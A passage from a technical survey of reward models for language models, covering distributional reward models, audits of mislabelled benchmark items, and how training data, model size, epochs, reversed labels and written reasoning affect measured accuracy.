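
where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable lies below the value in brackets. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the chance is 92 percent. If both standard deviations are 2, it falls to 64 percent.

Preference pairs alone cannot determine each response's mean and standard deviation, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add labels for whether a response reaches a lower and a higher quality threshold. These give two equations for each response, enough to work out its mean and standard deviation. In the experiments, the extra labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the predicted spread partly reflects those models' judgements.

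The standard deviations do not directly affect pairwise accuracy, because the formula gives the first response a probability above 50 percent whenever its mean is higher. The means alone decide the ranking, and like ordinary scores, they cannot represent a cycle. A model of this kind can be more accurate only if learning the standard deviations also improves its means. Fang and colleagues report gains over other methods on four datasets with divided votes, but they note that an earlier model of the same type, by Frick (2025), performed about as well as Bradley-Terry.

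More flexible distributions can represent cycles. Suppose a reward model assigns A the rewards 2, 4 and 9, B the rewards 1, 6 and 8, and C the rewards 3, 5 and 7, all equally likely. If one reward is drawn at random for each response, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. All three responses have a mean reward of 5, so ranking them by their means gives a tie instead of a cycle.

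Wang and colleagues built a reward model that can produce distributions of any shape. It uses diffusion, a technique better known from image generators, to refine random noise step by step into a reward. Repeating the process 32 times gives 32 possible rewards for one response. For helpfulness, the model's predictions were closer to the spread of repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2 than using the same distribution for every response, by all three measures. For correctness, they were closer by one measure and slightly further away by the other two.

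The model also produced several separate clusters of rewards more often when people disagreed. For helpfulness, it did so on 63.2 percent of responses that had both low and high human ratings, compared with 37.6 percent of responses whose ratings differed by no more than one point. Because the second figure is also substantial, separate clusters are only a rough sign of disagreement.

Better information about disagreement did not make the model more accurate on human choices. The model's two versions matched 62.5 and 63.0 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations, compared with 63.1 percent for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the scalar reward model whose network they reuse. Wang and colleagues rank responses by the average of the 32 rewards, which reduces the distribution to a single number.

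The distribution was more useful for deciding which pairs to skip. The diffusion model was 80.8 percent accurate on all helpfulness pairs from RMB, another reward model benchmark. When the researchers excluded the 30 percent of pairs where the reward distributions for the two responses overlapped most, accuracy on the rest was 88.1 percent.

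## Wrong labels in the test sets

When a reward model disagrees with a test label, the label may be wrong. A wrong label is one that a careful reviewer would overturn, not one on which people legitimately disagree. A 2026 audit of seven benchmarks flagged about 5 percent of the labels it analysed, with rates from under 1 percent to 32 percent across different parts of the data. In another 2026 audit, a language model judged 18 percent of randomly drawn labels in Anthropic's test set to be wrong, but other language models often disagreed.

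### Labels that stronger models reject

Land and Bikel reasoned that stronger models should agree with a correct label more often than weaker ones do, so a label is suspect if stronger models agree with it less often.

They applied this idea in the item response analysis described earlier, using 114 models' answers to 20,986 test items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better response: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, which presents the same answers in several styles. The other three are multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond in science, and versions of GSM8K and MATH in mathematics.

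The researchers began by dropping 1,822 items that could not show how agreement changes with ability, mostly because every general language model gave the same answer. They then estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which better models tended to do better, so that suspect labels would not distort the scale. With those abilities fixed, they fitted two curves to each of the 19,164 remaining items. One curve has to rise with ability until the strongest models always agree with the label, and the other has to fall until they never do. The score for an item compares the two fits:

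$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{falling}} - \ell_{\text{rising}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the models' answers under the best curve of each kind, averaged over the models. A positive score flags the label as probably wrong.

Suppose 60 percent of the weaker half of the models agree with a label, but only 10 percent of the stronger half do. A rising curve cannot fit this drop, so the best one is almost flat at 35 percent. A falling curve fits better, with a log-likelihood about 0.15 higher per model. Over 114 models, that makes the answers roughly 20 million times as likely under the falling curve. The actual evidence is weaker, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

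The audit flagged 874 items. To check the flags, Land and Bikel gave GPT-5.4 each item with other models' arguments for and against the label, and asked whether the label was correct, wrong or subjective. Excluding subjective items, 95 percent of the 200 highest-scoring items had wrong labels. Of all 874 flagged items, 81 percent had wrong or subjective labels, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged items. These rates imply that 6 to 7 percent of the analysed labels are wrong or subjective, and that the audit flagged a little over half of them.

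All of these figures depend on GPT-5.4's verdicts. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models on the panel, but removing it hardly changed the ranking of items. Mistakes that strong models share are a larger concern. If they all favour the same wrong answer, the score flags a correct label, and GPT-5.4 may well reject that label too. Land and Bikel read all of the items that scored above 0.05, about 500, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld labels they considered subjective.

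The fitted curves improve only slightly on a much simpler method. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models' outputs contradict the label gives 91.5 percent precision in the top 200.

### Flag rates by benchmark

The table combines the flag rates that Land and Bikel give for each part of the seven benchmarks. The rates exclude the dropped items, and they count flags, not confirmed errors.

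| Benchmark | Items analysed | Flagged | Flag rate | Range across parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 | 10.1% | 7% (safety) to 21% (precise instructions) |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 | 8.7% | 3% (code) to 14% (knowledge) |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 | 6.5% | 1% (mathematics, normal) to 32% (chat, hard) |
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 | 4.0% | under 1% (reasoning) to 13% (chat) |
| GPQA Diamond | 165 | 6 | 3.6% | – |
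| MATH, multiple choice | 4,861 | 21 | 0.4% | under 1% at every level |
| GSM8K, multiple choice | 1,296 | 5 | 0.4% | – |

The six GPQA flags are probably false alarms. Experts wrote these questions, and two other experts had to answer each one correctly before it entered the test. On the flagged questions, weaker models seem to guess while stronger ones choose the same plausible wrong answer, so accuracy falls as models get stronger even though the label is right.

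The audit can also miss obvious errors. On 27 of the dropped items, every general language model rejected the label, so there was no difference between strong and weak models to measure. Land and Bikel inspected these by hand and judged 22 labels wrong and 5 subjective.

The 21 percent rate for precise instructions matters because reward models score lowest in that domain of RewardBench 2. If all 23 flagged labels were wrong, a perfect reward model would fail on those prompts and score 79 percent on the 112 analysed. The best reward model scores 66.3 percent on the full set of 160, so the flagged labels could explain up to about 20 of the 34 points it loses. The true share is probably smaller, because a program checked these labels, and programs count words and sentences more reliably than language models do. Land and Bikel also found cases where the labelled response satisfied the constraint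 best but the models preferred a more fluent response.

The highest rate, 32 percent, is for RM-Bench's hard chat pairs. Each pair has a short chosen response and a longer, formatted rejected response that contains a planted factual error. Sometimes the short response is too short to be useful. In one flagged pair, the prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The chosen response only restates the task, while the rejected one contains working code. Other flags may be partly due to how the general models were instructed, which was to consider level of detail as well as accuracy. A reader who put accuracy first could defend some of those labels.

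### Where the errors come from

Most of the errors come from the rules that benchmark builders used to assign labels. A rule can mark a response as better without anyone checking which of the two is the better answer. In one RewardBench pair, about business etiquette in Japan, the label follows the scores of an earlier language-model judge. The judge scored the longer response higher even though that response claims that women are expected to lead business meetings. The task in another pair is to write a program that rounds an average to the nearest integer. The program labelled correct passed its unit tests but always rounds down.

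Other errors are copied from older datasets. In one GSM8K question, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The correct total is 240, but the key gives 150, and 240 is not among the options. In a JudgeBench pair about the path of a falling object, the correct length is 209.1 metres. The key changed to 198.7 when MMLU-Pro converted the problem to multiple choice, and JudgeBench copied the error. A reward model is therefore marked correct for preferring a response that gives 198.7 over one that gives 202.7, although both are wrong.

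The remaining items have no single best answer. In one MATH question, two options are identical except for a space. In a GSM8K question, the first paid hour of a carriage ride costs $15 and each hour after that is "twice the cost". The total for three paid hours is $75 if both later hours cost $30, or $105 if the price doubles every hour. Land and Bikel note that such items can still be useful in training, where noise averages out over many examples. In a test, a model is marked wrong if it picks the defensible answer that isn't labeled correct.

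### Anthropic's test conversations

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited the 8,552 test pairs in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. Because the labels come from people's preferences, there is no answer key to check them against, so the researchers looked for labels that conflict with those on similar conversations.

For each pair, the researchers found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They then gave a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, the conversation and both responses, and recorded the probability it assigned to the response people had chosen. They repeated this after adding one of the similar pairs and its label to the prompt as an example. If the examples changed the probability by an unusual amount in either direction, they treated the label as suspect. This step flagged 450 pairs.

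Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that had lowered the probability most, to check whether either label was objectively wrong. It confirmed 191 errors. In one, a user who has been drinking thinks he is fine to drive. The chosen response suggests he try driving to find out, while the rejected one recommends a bus or an Uber.

Some of the 191 errors are in the similar pairs rather than the flagged ones, so dividing 191 by 450 does not give an error rate. Gemini judged the label wrong in 31.5 percent of the flagged pairs and 18.4 percent of randomly drawn ones. If the random rate holds for the whole test set, about 1,570 labels are wrong by Gemini's standard, fewer than a tenth of them in the flagged pairs. Removing the 191 confirmed errors would then leave most of the wrong labels in place.

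The random rate may be too high because Gemini judged each random pair next to its most conflicting neighbour, which could make it more likely to report a contradiction. Song and colleagues collected no new human judgements that could settle this.

### When arbitrators disagree

The researchers repeated the check of the flagged pairs with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three arbitrators confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The table also shows how often three other language models rejected the human label when asked which response was better.

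| Test pairs | Number | Label rejected by the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 8,548 | 35% to 39% |
| Flagged, but cleared by Gemini | 275 | 53% to 61% |
| Errors confirmed by Gemini | 191 | 73% to 83% |
| Errors confirmed by at least two arbitrators | 118 | 79% to 91% |
| Errors confirmed by all three | 38 | 87% to 95% |

The other models agree with the arbitrators, but this is weaker support than it appears. They also disagree with more than half of the labels that Gemini cleared, so much of their disagreement with the labels comes from how the researchers selected the pairs. They are also all language models, so they may share preferences that people do not have.

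The arbitrators disagree mostly about which labels are wrong, not how many, although Song and colleagues argue that they differ mainly in how strict they are. Gemini found an error in 38.4 percent of the comparisons, Llama in 35.0 percent and Claude in 25.2 percent. If strictness were the only difference, Llama and Gemini would have found every error that Claude found, and any two arbitrators would have agreed on at least 87 percent of comparisons. They actually agreed on 60 to 68 percent, compared with the 53 to 57 percent expected if they had decided independently at the same rates.

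An older relabelling of the same dataset shows how much the result depends on the question asked. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better. In the mixed test set, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 3,475 pairs, disagreed on 1,376 and was evenly split on 175. Excluding ties, it disagreed with 28 percent of the labels. On one of the helpfulness test sets, it disagreed with 45 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Gemini's rate of 18.4 percent is lower, probably because its instructions excluded close calls.

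Neither figure separates mistakes from minority opinions. A 63 percent agreement rate, as in Anthropic's data, implies that between 24.5 and 37 percent of labels go against what most annotators would choose. An arbitrator that always chose the majority's preference would reverse that many labels even if no annotator had made a mistake.

The arbitrators may also apply a different standard from the annotators. Song and colleagues' prompt gives harmlessness priority over helpfulness, while Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful response in most conversations. Calling a preference label wrong requires a stated standard, and the number of wrong labels depends on that standard. If random pairs followed the same pattern as flagged ones, requiring all three arbitrators to agree would lower the error rate from 18.4 percent to about 4 percent.

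### The effect on measured accuracy

A reward model matches a test label when both are right or both are wrong. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, a reward model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured pairwise accuracy of

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 5 percent of labels are wrong, a reward model that is right 95 percent of the time has a measured accuracy of 90.5 percent. The model and the label are both right in 90.25 percent of cases and both make the same mistake in another 0.25 percent.

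| True accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 18.4% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86.0% | 78.4% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 70.0% | 65.8% |
| 60% | 59.0% | 58.0% | 56.3% |

Random label errors pull every score towards 50 percent, so they lower the scores of accurate reward models most. They also shrink the differences between models, by a tenth when 5 percent of labels are wrong, but do not change the models' expected order.

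The same formula can estimate true accuracy from a measured score. Song and colleagues trained an implicit reward model on Anthropic's data, and it matched 68.5 percent of the test labels. Its true accuracy would be about 70 percent if 4 percent of the labels were wrong, and 79 percent if 18.4 percent were. The higher estimate is probably too high, because wrong labels are likely more common on close pairs, where the reward model also does little better than chance. Removing only the 191 errors that Gemini confirmed raised the reward model's score to 69.2 percent.

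Wrong labels explain only part of reward models' shortfall from perfect accuracy on benchmarks with verified answers. The best JudgeBench score among the reward models compared earlier is 73.4 percent. Even if all the JudgeBench labels that Land and Bikel flagged were wrong, and the label errors were random, that model's true accuracy would be about 78 percent.

Label errors that follow a pattern can change how reward models rank. Suppose 5 percent of labels are wrong because the labelling rule favours formatted responses. A reward model with the same bias matches all of the wrong labels and 92 percent of the correct ones, so it scores 92.4 percent, although its true accuracy is 87.4 percent. A model that picks the better response in 95 percent of pairs, whether they are labelled correctly or not, scores lower, at 90.5 percent.

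### The Skywork-Reward-V2 anomaly

Land and Bikel found that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B often agrees with labels that are probably wrong. On the benchmarks that compare responses, it agreed with 78 percent of the flagged labels, while its peers agreed with 38 percent. It showed no such tendency on the multiple-choice tests.

False alarms probably don't explain why the Skywork model agrees with 78 percent of the flagged labels. According to GPT-5.4, about 19 percent of all flagged labels are correct. Even if the Skywork model agreed with all of those, it would still have to agree with about 73 percent of the wrong or subjective labels to reach 78 percent overall.

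Land and Bikel leave open two explanations, accidental contamination and over-fitting to benchmarks. Skywork trained the model on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. The pool came from public datasets, and the benchmarks draw on some of the same sources, so the training data may include test items and their labels. Land and Bikel could not check for overlap because Skywork released the training data for an earlier generation of its reward models but not for this one. Developers can also over-fit to a public benchmark without training on its test items, by creating training data that resembles it or by keeping whichever version of a model scores highest on it.

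They also acknowledge that a reward model can follow a benchmark's labelling rule without having seen its labels. About three quarters of the strongest flags on response comparisons are in RM-Bench, where the label often favours a short response over a detailed one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, describes RM-Bench as a test of resistance to style biases. A reward model trained to ignore length and formatting might therefore agree with many of these labels.

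Training a reward model on labels from the same source as the test set's labels can have a similar effect, as it may with the factuality labels in RewardBench 2. Wu and colleagues note that the original RewardBench favours reward models trained on preferences generated by GPT-4.

The anomaly is large enough to matter for rankings. Land and Bikel's strongest flags cover 63 of the 1,373 RewardBench 2 prompts they analysed, or 4.6 percent. If the Skywork model's extra 40 points of agreement apply to those prompts, they add about 1.8 points to its score on the benchmark, where it leads the next model by 2.0 points.

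## What training experiments change and fail to change

Choosing training pairs more carefully raises a reward model's accuracy on both human choices and verified answers. A larger or more capable underlying language model helps mainly on verified answers. Extra passes through the training data make little difference. Reversing 10 percent of the labels lowers accuracy by only about a point, although it makes the model less confident in its rankings.

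### Model size and quantity of data

In early experiments, adding training data produced small, steady gains in reward models' accuracy on human choices collected the same way as the training labels. Stiennon and colleagues, as cited by Shen and colleagues, estimated that each doubling of the training pairs, up to 65,000, raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. Meta's reward models were still improving at 2.9 million pairs.

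In 2024, Shen and colleagues trained reward models on increasingly large portions of four datasets. Models with 7 billion parameters gained less from each doubling of the data than smaller ones. With Anthropic's conversations, 10 to 25 percent of the pairs were enough to reach 95 percent of the final accuracy. On RewardBench, whose pairs came from other sources, more training data often failed to improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

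*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, and the one with more net upvotes counts as chosen. The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve test sets from other sources.

On three tests with planted errors or off-topic responses, the loss fell at every model size as training continued. On six tests with known answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none, the 7-billion-parameter model improved weakly on some and got worse on others, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. On three tests of human or AI preferences, more data did not steadily reduce the loss at any size.

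A higher loss does not always mean more ranking errors. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one response to another. A reward model that gives that response a 60 percent chance of being preferred has an average loss of 0.67, and one that gives it a 90 percent chance has an average loss of 0.98, but both rank the pair the same way. Accuracy is therefore a useful check, and the same paper reports it for 7- and 72-billion-parameter models trained on three public preference datasets without the StackExchange pairs. The table shows their accuracy on the two halves of Preference Proxy Evaluations, with the five correctness benchmarks averaged.

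| Training pairs | Human votes, 7B | Human votes, 72B | Correctness, 7B | Correctness, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000) | 63.3% | 64.8% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 63.2% | 65.1% | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 66.2% | 68.1% | 68.3% | 73.5% |

The researchers adjusted these scores for differences in length and formatting, so they can't be compared directly with the scores in earlier tables. Making the model ten times larger adds 1.4 to 2.0 points on human votes. On correctness, it adds 1.1 points with the smallest dataset and 5.2 with the largest. The gain is greatest on general knowledge, at 7 to 11 points, probably because a larger language model has stored more of the facts needed to check a response. Scores on mathematics change by about a point at most.

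Training on the StackExchange pairs first, then on one of these datasets, raised the larger model's accuracy on human votes by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Its accuracy on correctness rose by 5.3 points with HelpSteer2 but only 1.3 with RLHFlow, so the extra pairs helped most when the later dataset was small.

Wang and colleagues suggest that gains on human votes were small because their models learned preferences, such as favouring concise answers, that conflict with those of some voters. The accuracy ceiling may also have limited the gains, but it is probably not the main reason, because LM Arena's private reward model matched 75.3 percent of a different sample of votes from the same site, while the best WorldPM model matched 68.9 percent.

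### The source of the pairs

One can learn little about a dataset from its size alone. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites, and ran a fourth test using only the mathematics section of StackExchange.

| Source | Human votes | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% |
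| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% |

The choice of website changed accuracy by up to 7.7 points on human votes and 4.4 on correctness. Restricting the pairs to mathematics made almost no difference to either, even though Chatbot Arena's users ask about many subjects. The qualities voters favor may matter more than the range of topics.

### How Skywork selected 26 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* tried to improve existing labels. It selected its 26 million training pairs from the pool of 40 million in two stages.

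In the first stage, people labelled a relatively small set of pairs under strict rules. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but made the final decision themselves. The team used these pairs to test its reward model. Several language models labelled a larger set for training, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples in their prompts.

The reward model's errors determined which pairs the language models labelled next. For each human-labelled pair, let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gave to the response people chose. The team then retrieved $k$ similar unlabelled pairs, where

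$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. A pair that the model ranked wrongly brought in eight new ones, a pair with a probability of 0.6 brought in four, and a pair with a probability of 0.95 brought in one. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

The second stage was automated. The team trained a separate reward model on only the human-labelled pairs and used it as a filter. A pair stayed in the dataset if its original label agreed with this filter and also with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

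In experiments on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unselected pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model, whereas adding selected pairs steadily raised its average benchmark score. A model trained on about 290,000 selected pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reversing the labels of the discarded pairs and adding them back to the training data raised scores further, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

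The team also tested how much the annotators' working conditions mattered, with the same people labelling three comparable sets of pairs.

| Training data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Starting set only | 71.0 |
| Plus labels from people who saw only the conversation and responses | 71.4 |
| Plus labels from people who also had notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Plus labels from people who also had search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

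Models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before this test, so the first gain of 0.4 points could be due to chance. The gain of 3.2 points with the full procedure is much larger. In a separate test, filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points. Human labels were therefore most useful when annotators had a way to check the responses.

These averages combine tests of human choices with tests of correctness, so they don't show which kind of accuracy improved. Individual scores suggest that both did. Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model scored 62.2 percent on human votes and 62.5 percent on correctness. The new 3-billion-parameter Llama version scored 69.1 and 72.1 percent. Part of this gain may come from changes in training settings or from any benchmark items in the new training data.

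### Small models against 70-billion-parameter models

The Skywork models also show how far better data can compensate for size.

| Reward model | Human votes | Correctness | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 65.3% | 68.3% | 61.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6% | 70.5% | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 69.5% | 74.7% | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 75.1% | 78.2 |
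| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 69.1% | 72.1% | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 83.4% | 84.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (for comparison) | 64.2% | 64.4% | 76.5 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter version beats the 70-billion-parameter model on both human votes and correctness, but trails it by 8.2 points on RewardBench 2. About 6 of those points come from the Ties domain, where the smaller model scores 48.7 against 86.2. It is 8.3 points behind on factuality, but slightly ahead on mathematics and precise instructions. Better data made up for a fortyfold difference in size on some tests but not others.

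All the models in the new series trained on the same 26 million pairs, so their scores also isolate the effect of size. The Qwen3 version with 8 billion parameters scored 5.3 points higher on human votes and 6.8 points higher on correctness than the version with 0.6 billion. Its factuality score on RewardBench 2 was 79.8 percent, compared with 58.2 percent for the smaller model, but its mathematics score was only 77.0 percent, compared with 71.6. As in the WorldPM experiments, size helped most where a response had to be checked against known facts.

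The accuracy gain between the two Llama versions is harder to attribute to size. From 3 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy rises by 8.2 points on human votes and 11.3 on correctness, while the Qwen3 models gain only 1.1 and 0.4 points from 4 to 8 billion. Land and Bikel found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama version agrees unusually often with labels that are probably wrong.

### Base model, data mixture and epochs

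Malik and colleagues trained 120 scalar reward models while varying the base model (the language model from which training starts), the preference pairs, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data). They used two sets of preference pairs, the Tulu mixture of 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and an older Skywork mixture of 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets.

Training on the Tulu and Skywork mixtures together gave the best RewardBench 2 average for all five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 1.5 to 8.8 points above the better single mixture. The Tulu pairs helped most on factuality and the Skywork pairs on safety and focus, so the average can rise even when the score in one domain falls.

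The base model's earlier training also affected the score. With both mixtures, a reward model built on the original Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.9, while one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had further trained to follow instructions, averaged 72.8. Switching from the original Qwen 2.5 7B to its Instruct version raised the average from 68.2 to 73.3.

The researchers conclude that for mathematics, the base model matters far more than the preference pairs. The reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong in mathematics, scored 71.6 percent when trained on both mixtures. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 61.7 percent, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama version scored 69.9 percent. The Qwen model's lead over the 70-billion-parameter model is only three of 183 prompts and could easily be chance. But with the Tulu pairs alone, the Qwen model scored 64.5 percent,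 barely above the smaller Llama model's 63.9 percent.

Results from the newer Skywork models support the general finding. After training on the same 26 million pairs, the Qwen3 version with 0.6 billion parameters scored 71.6 percent in mathematics, while the Llama version with 1 billion scored 59.6 percent. At 8 billion parameters the difference nearly disappeared, with scores of 77.0 and 77.6 percent.

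A second epoch raised the RewardBench 2 average by 0.3 to 3.5 points at the two lower learning rates, but lowered it by 2.7 points at the highest. A third epoch never improved on the two-epoch average. Eight of the eighteen best models were trained for two epochs.

Malik and colleagues also ran some of these reward models on Preference Proxy Evaluations, which measures agreement with human votes separately from correctness. The table compares runs that differ in only one respect, with repeated runs averaged. Tulu 3 8B SFT is another language model derived from Llama 3.1 8B.

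| What changed | Human votes | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, from Tulu 3 8B SFT to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Tulu pairs) | 63.5% to 63.5% | 59.8% to 64.2% |
| Base model, same change (both mixtures) | 62.9% to 63.3% | 60.8% to 64.2% |
| Pairs, from Skywork to Tulu | 61.0% to 63.5% | 59.5% to 59.8% |
| Epochs, from one to two (Skywork pairs) | 61.0% to 61.1% | 59.5% to 59.3% |
| Epochs, from one to two (both mixtures) | 61.9% to 61.8% | 61.6% to 61.6% |

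Changing the base model improved correctness, and changing the training mixture improved accuracy on human votes, but each change barely affected the other measure. A second epoch affected neither. Each comparison is based on few runs, and two runs with the same settings differed by 2.0 points on correctness, so only the larger differences deserve much weight.

### Reversed training labels

When Shen and colleagues reversed 30 percent of the training labels in a 2024 study, their reward models lost 5 to 21 percent of their best accuracy. They nevertheless concluded that performance was unaffected until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were reversed. Such percentages understate the damage, because guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. A model that falls from 70 to 63 percent accuracy loses a tenth of its original accuracy but about a third of its advantage over guessing.

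In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment on Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs with two language models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Reversing 10 percent of labels at random lowered accuracy on the untouched test pairs by 0.9 points. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61 percent with up to 30 percent of labels reversed and fell to chance with 50 percent reversed.

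Confidence fell much sooner. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16 percent of labels were reversed for DeBERTa, and about 33 percent for Gemma. The Bradley-Terry model explains why the gap shrinks before the ranking changes. If a share $p$ of labels favours one response and a share $f$ of all labels is reversed at random, the new share and the score gap that fits it are

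$$p' = p(1-2f) + f, \qquad \text{gap} = \ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

When 80 percent of labels favour one response, the gap between the two responses' scores is 1.39. Reversing 10 percent of labels reduces the gap to 1.05, and reversing 30 percent reduces it to 0.49. The preferred response still scores higher as long as fewer than 50 percent of labels are reversed, but errors in the model's estimates can more easily change the order when the gap is smaller. Shen and colleagues likewise found that predicted probabilities moved towards 50 percent as they reversed more labels. This shift made one overconfident model's probabilities more accurate on RewardBench, where reversing 30 percent of labels reduced its average calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086.

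Individual rankings can also change while accuracy stays nearly the same. When trained with 10 percent of labels reversed, Wu's DeBERTa model ranked 11.3 percent of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1 percent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2 percent from wrong to right. Retraining can change some rankings even without new label errors, so the reversed labels may not have caused all of these changes.

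The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the largest score gaps, the signal stayed largely intact, but reversing the 30 percent with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. This is surprising, because the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts the model most when a label contradicts a confident ranking. If this holds on other data, mistakes on close pairs, where annotators are also least reliable, would be especially harmful.

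Tests with known answers show a similar gradual decline. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model averaged 84.3 percent on RewardBench with its original training labels, 75.7 percent when half of them were random, and 53.2 percent when all of them were. About half of the random labels would still be right by chance, so randomizing half of the labels is roughly equivalent to reversing a quarter of them.

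A control experiment by Malik and colleagues suggests that a change in training can affect a reward model's accuracy on correctness and on human votes differently. They reversed some of one model's training labels, but did not state how many. The model scored 54.5 percent on correctness and 62.2 percent on human votes, compared with 59.2 and 62.5 percent for a model trained with the same settings on the original labels. This is a single comparison, and another control with reversed labels fell to 50.9 percent on human votes, so enough wrong labels lower both.

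### Written reasoning

A fully matched test of written reasoning would train a scalar and a generative reward model from the same language model on the same pairs. The published comparisons control for less. F/S-RM comes closest on verified answers because it compares the same trained model with and without reasoning. The model was about 7 points more accurate on JudgeBench when it reasoned first than when it chose immediately. But the immediate choices still came from a generative model, and a purpose-built scalar model might have been more accurate.

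Reward models of similar size and origin allow a rough comparison of generative and scalar designs. On Preference Proxy Evaluations, the generative J1-Llama-70B, which writes out its reasoning, scored 66.3 percent on human votes and 72.9 percent on correctness. The scalar INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 64.2 and 64.4 percent. The 8-billion-parameter version of J1 scored 60.3 and 59.2 percent, below the older scalar Skywork model's 62.2 and 62.5 percent. Written reasoning may therefore help only when the language model is capable enough, although differences in training data could also explain these results.

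Taking a majority vote over 32 judgements from J1-Llama-70B raised its accuracy by only 0.7 points on human choices and 0.8 points on correctness, so most of its errors recur from one judgement to the next.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* lists JudgeBench accuracy for its own scalar reward models and for OpenAI's o3-mini, a general language model prompted as a judge, at three levels of reasoning effort. The o3-mini results show where more reasoning helps.

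| JudgeBench pairs | o3-mini, low effort | o3-mini, medium effort | o3-mini, high effort | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.0% | 62.3% | 67.5% | 70.1% |
| Reasoning | 69.4% | 86.7% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Mathematics | 83.4% | 85.7% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Code | 83.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 73.8% |

More effort added 20 points on reasoning and 17 on code, but only 4 to 5 on knowledge and mathematics. Reasoning can help a model work out an answer from information in the question, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned. The scalar reward model scored slightly higher on knowledge but much lower on reasoning and code.

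The evidence for a benefit on human choices is weaker. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training a generative reward model to solve the task before judging responses slightly raised accuracy on correctness items but lowered it on preference items, until further reinforcement learning made up the loss. Working out the right answer is of limited help in predicting a choice that depends on tone or level of detail.

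## Errors over length and style

Reward models often rank a wrong response above a right one because the wrong one is longer or has more formatting. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 picks the right response in 91.9 percent of comparisons when the right response is more elaborate, but in 70.1 percent when the wrong response is more elaborate. Most of the leading reward models of 2024 scored below 50 percent in the second case. People also like some length and formatting, so when human choices are the standard, a reward model's preference for them is an error only if it is stronger than people's.

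### How RM-Bench separates style from content

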